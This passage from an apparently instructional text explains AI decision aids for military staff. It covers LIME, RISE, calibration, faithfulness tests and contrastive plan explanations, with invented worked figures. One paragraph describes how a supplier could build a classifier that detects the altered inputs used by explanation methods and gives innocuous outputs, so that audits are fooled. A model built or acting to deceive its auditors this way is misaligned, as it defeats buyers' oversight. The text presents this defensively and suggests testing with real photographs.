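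Legal advisers need explanations at two times. In Maathuis's account of targeting, staff first select and check targets and estimate the collateral damage. They then match the targets with weapons and judge proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. She suggests that users of a decision aid would ask why it rates an attack as proportional or disproportional. An adviser can't answer that from a single score without knowing which harms the aid counted. Maathuis also lists military-legal regulators among those who help to design, standardise and certify the models. Their questions arise long before any attack and concern how the aid estimates harm in general.

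### Testing the division between analysts and commanders

The first and third rows of the table are separate because analysts and commanders use an assessment differently. An analyst writes it for other people to rely on, so she has to know where each statement comes from and whether another hypothesis fits the same evidence. The commander receives it along with many others and can't reopen the sources of each. He has to decide how much to risk on it, so he needs to know what it assumes and where it could be wrong. Baber and colleagues also say that the explanation for an analyst is likely to differ from the one for the manager she briefs, but they did not compare the two groups.

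The CETaS study's findings, as the British trade association techUK (2024) lists them, support part of the division. National security decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before basing decisions on its work. Without a robust assurance process, they were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine causes. They would presumably accept "the convoy has left the depot" more readily than "the convoy left because an attack is coming". This concern with risk and limits is consistent with the table.

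But these decision-makers were also more willing to trust an insight from AI when interpretable, non-AI sources corroborated it. So they cared about sources too, though probably in less detail than analysts do. An analyst wants to read the intercepted message, while a decision-maker may only want to know that a photograph and a human source independently support the same conclusion. An explanation that gave commanders assumptions and risks but no corroboration would leave out something these decision-makers valued.

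The groups are also less uniform than they appear in the table. Technical knowledge varied greatly among the decision-makers, and participants in the study repeatedly suggested that they needed a basic understanding of AI and its assurance before making important decisions with it. One general might understand a statement such as "this model was not tested on winter images" while another might not. Analysts also differ, and the researchers in Defence Intelligence had to drop one of their seven interviews because someone recruited as an analyst did a significantly different job.

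The division therefore works best as a default for what each person sees first, and everyone should be able to see the rest on request. The evidence for it is also British and concerns national security decision-makers, some of whom may never command troops. A commander with two minutes to respond to a missile might accept much less corroboration than a minister with a day to think.

Even a good list of needs will become outdated as AI takes over parts of these jobs. *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered AI* (2026), a paper for the STO meeting IST-210, describes shifting roles among NATO's staff and repeats a warning that people and AI may develop ways of reasoning that do not match. An analyst who now extracts facts from reports may soon spend her day checking facts that software has extracted. She would then need to know much more about how the software fails, which is listed in the table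 as a question for her commander.

### From "explainable" to a requirement

NATO's review of STO research recommends that AI be explainable. This is a reasonable guide for researchers, but a contract requirement that "the system shall be explainable" is too vague to test. A contractor could add coloured highlights to every output and claim to have complied.

The abnormality detector from the Chalmers thesis can illustrate how to improve on this. Suppose a project wants such a tool to alert crews when a track behaves strangely. This scenario and all the figures below are invented.

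The project starts with the user. Its first requirement is for the surveillance operator, because she sees an alert first and decides whether to pass it on. The other people who may eventually act on the alert have their own requirements.

To find out what an operator needs explained, the team watches six operators handle alerts in a simulator. They accept too many false alerts, mostly when the software has joined radar returns from birds or waves into a single track. In interviews afterwards, several operators say they would like to know how the algorithm works. But a description of the algorithm would not have prevented these mistakes, while seeing the radar returns behind the track probably would have. The explanation should therefore answer the question "on what data is this alert based?"

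In the simulator, a report loses most of its value about 20 seconds after the alert. The operator spends half of that time on the radio, which leaves about ten seconds to read and decide. That is too little time to read a paragraph of text and act on it.

The last step is a test of success, for which the team needs to know how operators perform without the explanation. In 200 simulated alerts, of which 60 are false, they reject on average 30 of the false alerts and 7 of the 140 correct ones. That makes 37 mistakes. The team decides that the explanation is worth its cost if it halves the number of false alerts that operators accept, without making them reject more correct ones. The requirement could then read:

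> When the aid marks a track as abnormal, it shall show the surveillance operator which movement triggered the alert and which radar plots support the track. A trained operator shall be able to accept or reject the alert within 20 seconds while carrying out normal radio duties. In a simulator test with 60 false and 140 correct alerts, operators shall on average reject at least 45 of the false alerts and at most 7 of the correct ones.

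An aid that just meets this requirement would reduce the mistakes from 37 to 22. The limit on rejecting correct alerts is essential because operators could otherwise achieve this reduction by rejecting nearly every alert.

The officer who receives the operator's reports needs a different explanation, because he has to decide whether to send a fighter to investigate without seeing the plots. He mainly needs to know when the aid fails. The explanation might be a sentence in the briefing before the mission, such as a warning that false alerts are three times as common over rough seas. The project could test this by checking whether officers who heard the briefing ask for a second source in bad weather more often than those who did not.

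Neither requirement names a technique, so the contractor might use an elaborate method to calculate which plots influenced the alert most, or simply display all the plots from the last minute. If the simple display lets operators reject 45 of the 60 false alerts, the project has no reason to pay for the elaborate method.

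## Explaining classifications and predictions

Developers usually explain a decision aid's classification or prediction with *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. In a photograph, the parts might be small patches, which software can colour by score to make a heat map. Attributions are meant to show users why the model produced an output, and developers add an estimate of uncertainty to show how uncertain the output is. Either can misdescribe the model, so a project also has to check *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

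### LIME: a simple model around one output

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, can explain any classifier without access to its inner workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model may be far too complex to summarise as a whole and still behave fairly simply for inputs close to the one in question. For a single picture, the method works like this:

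1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the recorded outputs, so that the copies with the largest weights count most.

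The numbers in the weighted sum are the attributions. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing no more than ten patches. Each copy has weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width the developer chooses.

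An invented example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose an aid labels a vehicle in a thermal image as armoured, with a probability of 0.90. The image has two patches of interest, the heat of the engine and the track marks on the ground. That makes only four possible copies, so the software can run them all:

| Patches kept | Model's output | Simple model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
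| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Engine heat only | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Track marks only | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If all four copies count equally, the effect of a patch is the average difference it makes. Engine heat adds 0.35 without the track marks (0.60 − 0.25) and 0.55 with them (0.90 − 0.35), which averages 0.45. Track marks add 0.10 without the heat and 0.30 with it, which averages 0.20. The fitted model is therefore

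g = 0.20 + 0.45 × engine heat + 0.20 × track marks

where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is not.

The errors of 0.05 arise because this classifier responds to the combination of heat and tracks, while the explanation is a plain sum with no term for combinations. An analyst who sees the scores 0.45 and 0.20 won't learn that track marks matter three times as much when the engine is warm, which she might want to know if the vehicle had been standing cold for hours.

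The scores also depend on the developer's settings. LIME normally gives the least weight to the copy with both patches missing, because that copy is furthest from the original. If its weight were zero, the simple model would fit the other three copies exactly, with effects of 0.55 and 0.30 and an intercept of 0.05. The score for track marks would then be half again as high as before, even though the classifier and the image are unchanged. The two patches keep the same ranking here, but with dozens of patches the ranking may change.

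Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged such limits. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of image patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A weighted sum may also be unable to describe a model that behaves irregularly even close to the original input. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which seems a sensible requirement for a military decision aid.

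Speed is another limit. Explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one picture classified by a large image network took around ten minutes. Computers have become faster since 2016, but the method still has to run the model again for every copy, and an analyst may have only a minute to wait for an explanation.

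LIME shows which parts of the input raised the score, which partly answers "why this?", one of the six questions a user might ask. It can also help answer "why not that?" if the software generates a second explanation for the alternative label and shows the two side by side.

### LIME on a chessboard and in a simulated drone flight

As a simple example, suppose a chess program recommends moving a bishop after evaluating the opponent's possible replies. Developers could use LIME with each reply as one part of the input, and LIME might identify three attacking replies as the ones that affected the recommendation most.

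This form of explanation would suit military staff, who also judge a move by what the opponent could do next. But producing it would show only that the method can run on a program that evaluates moves, not that the explanation helps anyone choose better ones. Developers could check whether the three replies influenced the program by changing the position slightly to rule out one of them, then seeing whether the evaluation changes as LIME implies. To find out whether the explanation helps, they would need to compare the moves people choose with and without it.

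Chess also shows a weakness in explaining a model's output by removing parts of its input. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* notes that the king can't be removed to measure its importance, because the resulting position would be illegal. The study's adapted version of LIME also moves pieces to other squares, and on 102 chess puzzles it did about as well as the best existing techniques. Military inputs present a similar problem. An aid that assesses a brigade's position can't sensibly run with the brigade deleted, and a thermal camera never produces an image with a grey patch where the engine should be.

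*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a military demonstration of LIME from the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. The software puts the user in the place of a drone operator. The drone flies ahead of the main force and looks for hostile air defence systems in an area where military vehicles stand among civilian infrastructure. Recognition software marks suspected targets in the video, and a LIME heat map beside the video shows which parts of the image influenced the recognition. The user confirms each suspected target, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

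Airbus supplied the recognition software as a black box, so the team needed a method that uses only inputs and outputs. LIME works this way, so it can also be applied to quite different sensors, such as the radar images in *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (2023). The synthetic video comes from an Airbus environment for training pilots. The interface loads the detections and LIME data from a server during playback, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the method could keep up with a live camera.

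Osswald and colleagues wrote that the heat maps let users evaluate the quality of the classifications. Their software collects users' reactions, but the paper reports none, so this claim remains unproven. The team, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and two companies, built the demonstrator to provide a concrete case for discussions about ethics. That purpose does not require evidence that heat maps help operators reject more false targets.

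### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE, or randomized input sampling for explanation, does without the simple model. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for pictures. The software lays a random mask over the picture, hiding some areas and leaving others visible, and records the model's output. After doing this with thousands of masks, it averages them, and each mask counts in proportion to the output it produced. Areas that were visible when the output was high come out bright:

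S(λ) = 1 / (N · p) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

S(λ) is the score of pixel λ, N is the number of masks, and p is the average share of the picture that a mask leaves visible. I ⊙ Mᵢ is the picture under mask i, and f is the model's output for it. Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, with values in between at soft edges.

In the armoured vehicle example, with each of the four copies used once, a patch's score is the average output of the copies that include it. Engine heat scores 0.75, the average of 0.90 and 0.60. Track marks score 0.625, the average of 0.90 and 0.35. These scores don't have the same meaning as LIME's. A patch of empty sky that made no difference would score 0.525, the average of all four outputs, so 0.625 is only a little above the score of an irrelevant patch. An interface that coloured the picture by raw score would make the sky look important.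 It should show the difference from the overall average, which is 0.225 for the heat and 0.10 for the tracks.

RISE doesn't require dividing the image into patches first or assuming that their effects add up, but it still has to run the model thousands of times. Its explanations are even more limited than LIME's explanations for text, because a heat map only marks a location. If the bright spot lies on the rear of the vehicle, the analyst can't tell whether the classifier responded to the temperature there, the shape of the exhaust or the dust behind it.

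### How sure the model is

Most classifiers already attach a probability to each output. It comes from a single set of weights, and slightly different training could have produced another set that fits the same examples equally well. The two versions would agree about familiar vehicles and might disagree about a strange one. A Bayesian neural network takes this into account by treating the weights as uncertain. It averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights w, and each set counts according to how probable it is given the training data D:

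p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input and y the label. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

Repeated dropout is a cheap way to do so. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off when the network goes into use. If they leave it on and run the same picture through T times, each run uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different probability. The software reports the average and the spread:

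average p̄ = (1/T) × Σ pₜ

spread s = √[(1/T) × Σ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Suppose five runs, each using a different version of the network, give one vehicle scores of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.75, and another 0.74, 0.76, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.77. Both average 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first vehicle and 0.01 for the second. The consistent scores for the second vehicle indicate that the evidence is mixed. The scores for the first vary more, perhaps because training included few vehicles like it, and an analyst would have more reason to look for another source.

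The spread indicates how sure the model is, and a large spread hints at when it fails, but neither shows her what the doubt is about. A small spread doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because every version was trained on the same data. If all the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud, all five runs may classify a muddy tractor as a tank.

The probabilities themselves can also be wrong. *Confidence calibration* is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. It is a property of the model, unlike trust calibration, which also involves the user. Checking it requires labelled test cases, which engineers sort into groups by stated probability. They compare each group's average probability with its share of correct outputs, then combine the gaps:

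calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average probability in b|

where b is a group, n_b its size and n the total. Suppose an aid gives 200 test vehicles an average probability of 0.90 and gets 140 of them right. It gives another 100 an average of 0.60 and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the error is (200/300) × 0.20, or about 0.13. The breakdown by group is more useful than the total here, because this aid is overconfident exactly where a user would be most inclined to believe it.

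Overconfidence can also distort the heat map. LIME and RISE run the model on pictures with parts missing, and its training data probably included no such pictures. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that common neural classifiers for images and tables are badly calibrated on these inputs. In the vehicle example, the grey patch that hides the tracks might account for part of the 0.60 output for engine heat alone, and the attribution would then wrongly credit that part to the engine. The paper proposes ReCalX, which corrects the model's probabilities on altered inputs before the explanation uses them.

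### Useful to engineers first

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) contributed to the STO's work on military AI before it reviewed techniques for explaining deep networks. At the 2018 meeting in Bordeaux, Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues presented *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, which discusses uses from surveillance to cyber security. FOI's later review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists four military reasons for wanting explanations: users need an accurate picture of how their system behaves, specialists may want to learn tactics that a system has discovered, systems must obey the law, and developers need to find flaws before deployment.

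FOI concluded that the techniques were mainly useful for the last of these, and that more research was needed on whether they also help users, support the development of tactics or ensure compliance with the law. This conclusion comes from one national agency's reading of the scientific literature, not from a trial. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly finds attribution helpful for triage, debugging and first audits, but insufficient on its own when someone needs to know how a model reached its output internally.

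Engineers benefit most from explanations because their usual check, accuracy on test data, can miss a model's reliance on misleading patterns. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test data often contains the same misleading patterns as the training data. A model that has learned to look for mud will then pass. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This single explanation was enough to make an engineer suspicious of a problem that the accuracy figure had not revealed.

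*ATRACT* (2026), a project on robotic support for casualty triage, uses a classifier that recognises injuries from people's movements. Heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal signals, showed that the raised hand of someone with a head injury influenced the classification, which is reasonable. For arm injuries, background objects also had some influence. An engineer can respond by filming the same movements somewhere else, but a medic who has to find a casualty can't.

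### How attributions go wrong

An attribution may be unstable, meaning that a second run on the same model and picture produces a different heat map. LIME and RISE choose their altered copies at random, and *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023) notes that changing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, can greatly change an explanation. The article also cites comparisons of over 50 methods that found strong, systematic disagreement between them.

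*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and calls instability an unavoidable result of replacing a complex model with a simple one. It argues that in institutions that must reason consistently, an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. This seems only partly right. The variation from random sampling shrinks as the number of copies grows, and the two-patch example has none because the software runs every combination. The explanation still depends on settings such as the width σ, which moved the score for track marks from 0.20 to 0.30, and more computing power doesn't settle which width is correct.

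Unstable explanations are easy to detect. Engineers can repeat the explanation with several random seeds, and with tiny changes to the image that don't change the model's output, and report how much the patch scores vary. If the top-scoring patch changes from run to run, the decision aid shouldn't single one out.

Correlated features can cause errors that repeating the calculation won't reveal. Suppose the heat of the armoured vehicle is visible in two patches, the engine cover and the exhaust, and the classifier reacts to heat in either of them exactly as it did before. With the eight possible combinations of patches weighted equally, the engine cover and the exhaust each score 0.225, and the track marks score 0.25. Track marks now rank first, although heat as a whole still matters more to the classifier. The calculation is correct and gives the same result every time, but hiding one hot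 patch changes nothing when the other is visible, so the two share the credit for heat.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on artificial problems where the correct explanation was known. According to their conference abstract, correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. One remedy for correlation is to hide related patches together. In the example, hiding both patches of heat lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.35, which ranks heat first again. However, this requires knowing which features belong together, which may not be obvious with radar or signals data.

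A heat map can look convincing but have little to do with the model. People expect an explanation of "tank" to highlight the tank, so a method that only traced the outlines of objects would satisfy them. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) cites checks in which heat maps from widely used methods that rely on the network's internal signals depended only weakly on what the network had learned. A randomisation test can detect this problem. Engineers scramble the network's weights so that it no longer recognises anything, then make the heat map again. If the new map still neatly highlights the tank, the original map wasn't evidence of what the network used.

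Overlap with the right object is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful. Akter et al. (2026) argue this for medical scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Little overlap is also weak evidence that a map is unfaithful. Somani (2025) notes in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that a faithful map shows the basis of the decision, which may be a small part of the object. For example, a map with one bright dot on a tank's exhaust could look wrong but accurately show what the model used.

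A supplier could also deliberately mislead a buyer who receives a black box and relies on heat maps to judge it. The altered copies that LIME and RISE use look different from real pictures, so a model can be built to recognise them and give innocuous outputs. The best protection is probably to test the model with real photographs that differ in the relevant respect, such as the same vehicle on mud and on asphalt.

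### Faithfulness tests and why they disagree

Most tests of faithfulness alter the picture in the order of the heat map's scores and measure how the model's output changes. In a deletion test, engineers remove the highest-scored parts first, and the output should drop quickly if the scores are faithful. In the example with two patches, removing the engine heat first lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.35, while removing the track marks first lowers it only to 0.60, so LIME's order passes. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order, and the output should then rise quickly.

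*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* apply the same idea to a small set of parts, R, that the explanation presents as the reasons:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here, s is the probability the model assigns to its original label. Good reasons have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them lowers s substantially, and a low sufficiency score, because s barely drops when they are the only input.

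Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently. In the version of the example with two hot patches, suppose one explanation identifies the engine cover and another identifies the track marks. The engine cover alone gives an output of 0.60, a loss of 0.30, while the track marks alone give 0.35, a loss of 0.55, so the engine cover ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing the engine cover does not lower the output, because the exhaust is still visible, but removing the track marks lowers it by 0.30, so the track marks rank higher on comprehensiveness.

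Another measure, *infidelity*, checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that actually happens, and averages the squared difference over many alterations:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where φ is the list of attributions and I is the alteration. Lower is better. The first version of the example, with one hot patch, produced two LIME explanations, one with scores of 0.45 and 0.20 and one with 0.55 and 0.30. If the testers only ever remove one patch at a time, the second predicts every change exactly and has an infidelity of zero, against 0.01 for the first. If they remove both patches equally often, the first wins, with about 0.007 against 0.013. The formula is the same in both cases, and the winner depends on which alterations the testers chose.

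Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because it leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think these choices have to be justified by the setting. Their example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses a loan, where the law and its purpose settle some of the choices but not others.

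This argument applies well to decision aids. If an officer takes "engine heat" to mean that the aid would not have given the same output without the heat, comprehensiveness is the fitting test. If an investigator takes it to mean that the heat was enough to produce the output, the fitting test is sufficiency. A project team therefore needs to decide what users should take the explanation to mean before it can choose a test.

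Other measures are easier to pass than they look. One checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the full picture and the empty one. Attributions of 0.45 and 0.20 pass because they sum to 0.65, which equals 0.90 − 0.25, even though the simple model behind them is off by 0.05 for every copy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods guarantee this sum by design, which makes the check trivial for them. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the *faithfulness estimate*, which runs from −1 to 1 according to how well the attributions agree with the changes in the prediction. It is convenient for comparing methods, but it depends on how the testers alter the features.

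The main finding of the recent literature is that the results of faithfulness tests depend on how the tests are done. Removing a patch means replacing it with something else, and grey, black, blur and noise can all give different results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore tests with two kinds of replacement. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the usual tests can treat methods unfairly, because removing input according to one method's scores may destroy more of it than using another's.

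*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heat-map methods on breast scans. Grad-CAM did best over the whole deletion test, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better on the highest-scoring areas alone. Their overall results were similar, even though their maps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion. The comparable military case is a false alarm, such as a tractor that the aid has labelled as a missile launcher. Two heat maps could score the same for faithfulness and still give an operator quite different impressions of that tractor.

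No single score can therefore certify an explanation, but a project can still write a requirement that excludes the worst ones. Simple comparisons are valuable here, since popular methods have often done no better than simple baselines at finding the features that matter, according to the evaluations that *This Looks Distinctly Like That* cites. With invented figures, a requirement for the thermal classifier might read:

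> On 200 test images, including 60 that the aid labels wrongly, removing the three patches that score highest on the heat map shall lower the probability the aid gives its label by at least twice as much, on average, as removing three random patches. This shall also hold for those 60 images alone, and whether the testers grey out the patches or blur them. The highest-scoring patch shall be the same in at least nine of ten runs with different random seeds. The heat map shall change visibly when the testers scramble the model's weights.

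A contractor can run all of this in a laboratory without operators. If the budget is short, the separate condition for wrong labels is the one to keep, because analysts need help rejecting those outputs, and an average over mostly correct labels could hide poor explanations of the wrong ones.

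## Explaining recommended plans and generated text

A recommended course of action is harder to judge than a label on a vehicle, which someone can usually check. A headquarters carries out only one of its candidate plans, so nobody learns how the others would have turned out. The best choice also depends on how much delay the commander would accept in return for fewer losses, which no sensor can measure. Some newer aids use language models to write plans or intelligence summaries, and the models can also write reasons for them. Heat maps do little to explain either recommended plans or generated text.

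### Why plan A rather than plan B

Staff who receive a recommended plan want to know why the aid ranked it above another plan, which assumptions the ranking depends on, and what would reverse it. Feature attribution could show which inputs raised the plan's score, but an input such as good weather might raise every plan's score equally and so have no effect on the choice. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why A instead of B?", where B is an alternative the user has in mind.

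For an aid that adds up weighted scores, as Kott and colleagues suggested, the answer is a subtraction:

A's lead over B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

The w's are again the weights, and the a's and b's are the scores of the two plans. Suppose a headquarters compares two plans for moving a brigade to a river. Higher scores are better, so a high score for risk means a safer plan.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | A's weighted lead |
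|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Risk | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| Supply | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

An aid that displayed only "Plan A" would hide the fact that the two plans' totals differ by just 0.01. Plan A is faster, and Plan B is better on both other criteria. Moving 0.05 of weight from time to risk lowers A's total to 0.60 and raises B's to 0.625, and a shift of 0.015 is enough to put B ahead. Hardly any commander could state her priorities that precisely, so the aid should show that the plans are effectively tied and that she has to choose between speed and safety.

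The scores are as uncertain as the weights. Plan A loses its lead if its time score falls from 0.80 to 0.78, but few officers know what a difference of 0.02 means in practice. If the aid deducts 0.1 for each hour of travel, it can convert the difference to time and report that the plans are level once A takes 12 minutes longer than expected. Officers can judge how much 12 minutes matters from experience, such as watching an armoured column cross a narrow bridge.

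Some assumptions are about facts that staff can check. Suppose A's time score assumes that a certain bridge is intact and would fall to 0.3 if a detour were needed, while B doesn't use the bridge. If p is the probability that the bridge is down, A's expected total is 0.62 − 0.25p, and A is better than B only if p is below 4%. This threshold may be the most useful result the aid could report, because it shows staff why they should have the bridge checked before they argue about weights.

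Users will also ask about plans that the aid didn't list, such as crossing at a ford further north. The software can add the ford as a condition, plan again and compare the best result with plan A. This shows any disadvantages of the user's idea, according to the aid's own data. If the aid's map gives the wrong depth for the ford, the comparison will contain the same mistake, so the aid should show the depth it assumed.

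### Plans learned in a simulation

Weighted scores are easy to explain because the calculation is simple. Other planning software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulated environment and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more rewards for good results. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper for a meeting of the STO's Modelling and Simulation Group, applies this to wargames. It describes agents that work together and share experience, and a technique that shortens training by running many copies of the simulation at once. The paper judges machine learning to be "highly effective" in this field, but an agent can play a wargame very well without giving a commander any idea why it moved a battalion.

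One common type of agent estimates a value for each action it could take and chooses the highest:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and the r's are the rewards the agent expects from then on. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Attacking now has the higher Q" is accurate but does not explain why. Developers can give a fuller explanation by keeping a separate total for each kind of reward.

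Suppose an agent recommends attacking now, which it values at 10, over waiting for artillery, which it values at 8. The value of attacking might break down into 40 for ground gained, −25 for losses and −5 for fuel, and the value of waiting into 30, −12 and −10. From this breakdown, a commander can see that attacking gains more ground and uses less fuel but about doubles the losses. If she weighted losses 25% more heavily, waiting would score higher, at 5 against 3.75.

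That recalculation is only approximate because the agent estimated both values assuming it would keep following its original priorities. An agent trained from the start to avoid losses might attack differently, which would change its estimates for both options. Developers would have to retrain the agent with the new rewards to find out, and a headquarters is unlikely to do that during an operation.

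The values also depend on the assumption that the enemy will fight like the simulated opponent. An agent that practised against a passive opponent may recommend a bold advance that would fail against an active one. The explanation should therefore list the enemy moves that the agent predicts, in an order that an intelligence officer can follow, so that she can dispute them. If she thinks a counterattack from the south is more likely, staff can rerun the simulation with that counterattack. Experiments with users, such as the Australian ones with a planning agent, are needed to test whether this helps people make better plans.

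### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All these explanations start from the option the aid recommends. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the main flaw in explainable AI for decision support. He regards contrastive explanation as a form of persuasion, since it tells users why the recommended option is right and the others are wrong. A user who suspects that B is better is not given the case for B. She also learns nothing about how B compares with a third option, because every comparison includes the recommended one. The table for the two brigade plans avoids the first problem by showing where B is stronger, but with five plans it would still not compare the alternatives with each other.

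Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The aid normally makes no recommendation, though it may narrow the options to a few plausible ones. The user picks whichever hypothesis she wants to examine, and the aid gives her the evidence for and against it. She can then examine another or compare any two, and she makes the decision herself.

His example is a doctor diagnosing a patch of skin. The aid highlights three of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for and against it. The patch's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding count in favour, while the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against. The screen does not show which of the three conditions the software rates as most likely.

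Miller bases the design on research into how people reach judgements. When something puzzles them, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on an answer that they may revise later. An aid that makes a recommendation gives the user a second puzzle, which is why the machine recommended it, and conventional explanations address only that second puzzle. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an opinion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show the negative evidence prominently, though the finding comes from medical training, not from a test of Miller's design.

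An intelligence analyst could use such an aid to examine her belief that the enemy will attack in the north. One of the tools Miller mentions is *weight of evidence*, which measures how far an observation e favours a hypothesis h:

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction compares how likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose reconnaissance finds bridging equipment in the north. The probability of seeing it there is 0.6 if the attack is coming in the north and 0.2 if it isn't, so the observation favours her hypothesis by 3 to 1. Reconnaissance also finds no ammunition stocks there. That has a probability of 0.2 if she is right and 0.8 if she is wrong, which is 4 to 1 against. If she started with even odds, she now has odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Because the weights are logarithms, the software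 can add them and draw them as bars on either side of a line.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the four probabilities, which someone had to estimate. It also requires the observations to be independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If a second report from the same drone flight describes the same bridging equipment and the aid counts it as a new observation, the odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and the analyst becomes more confident without any new evidence. She can catch this error only if every bar links to its source.

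Miller acknowledges that the design probably won't reduce the mental effort of a decision, because users have to consider more information than they would with a single recommendation. They may also like it less. He describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that made people think before they could follow the machine, for instance by requiring their own answer before they saw its recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance but produced no statistically significant gain in overall performance, and participants liked these versions least. But when Miller polled more than 100 people at a talk, all but three said they would prefer an adviser who comments on their proposals to one who announces the answer. The poll is weak evidence that staff would want to use such an adviser every day, because people who only imagine one don't have to do the extra work.

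Users could also ignore the evidence, just as many ignore explanations. When Miller observed expert board-game players using an AI assistant, many did not really engage with its recommendations, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their decisions. He hopes people will pay more attention when they control which options to examine, but he presents only a conceptual framework and a simple prototype and does not report a trial.

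Planners can easily underestimate how long this approach takes. With three hypotheses and six pieces of evidence for each, an analyst has 18 items to weigh. At 20 seconds each, that takes six minutes, too long for a commander who has two minutes to respond to a missile. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The week-long planning task fits this description well. NATO's summary of the HFM-377 symposium raises the concern that human factors could again be the first thing sacrificed for speed, and staff in a hurry might well skip the hypotheses and ask the software for an answer.

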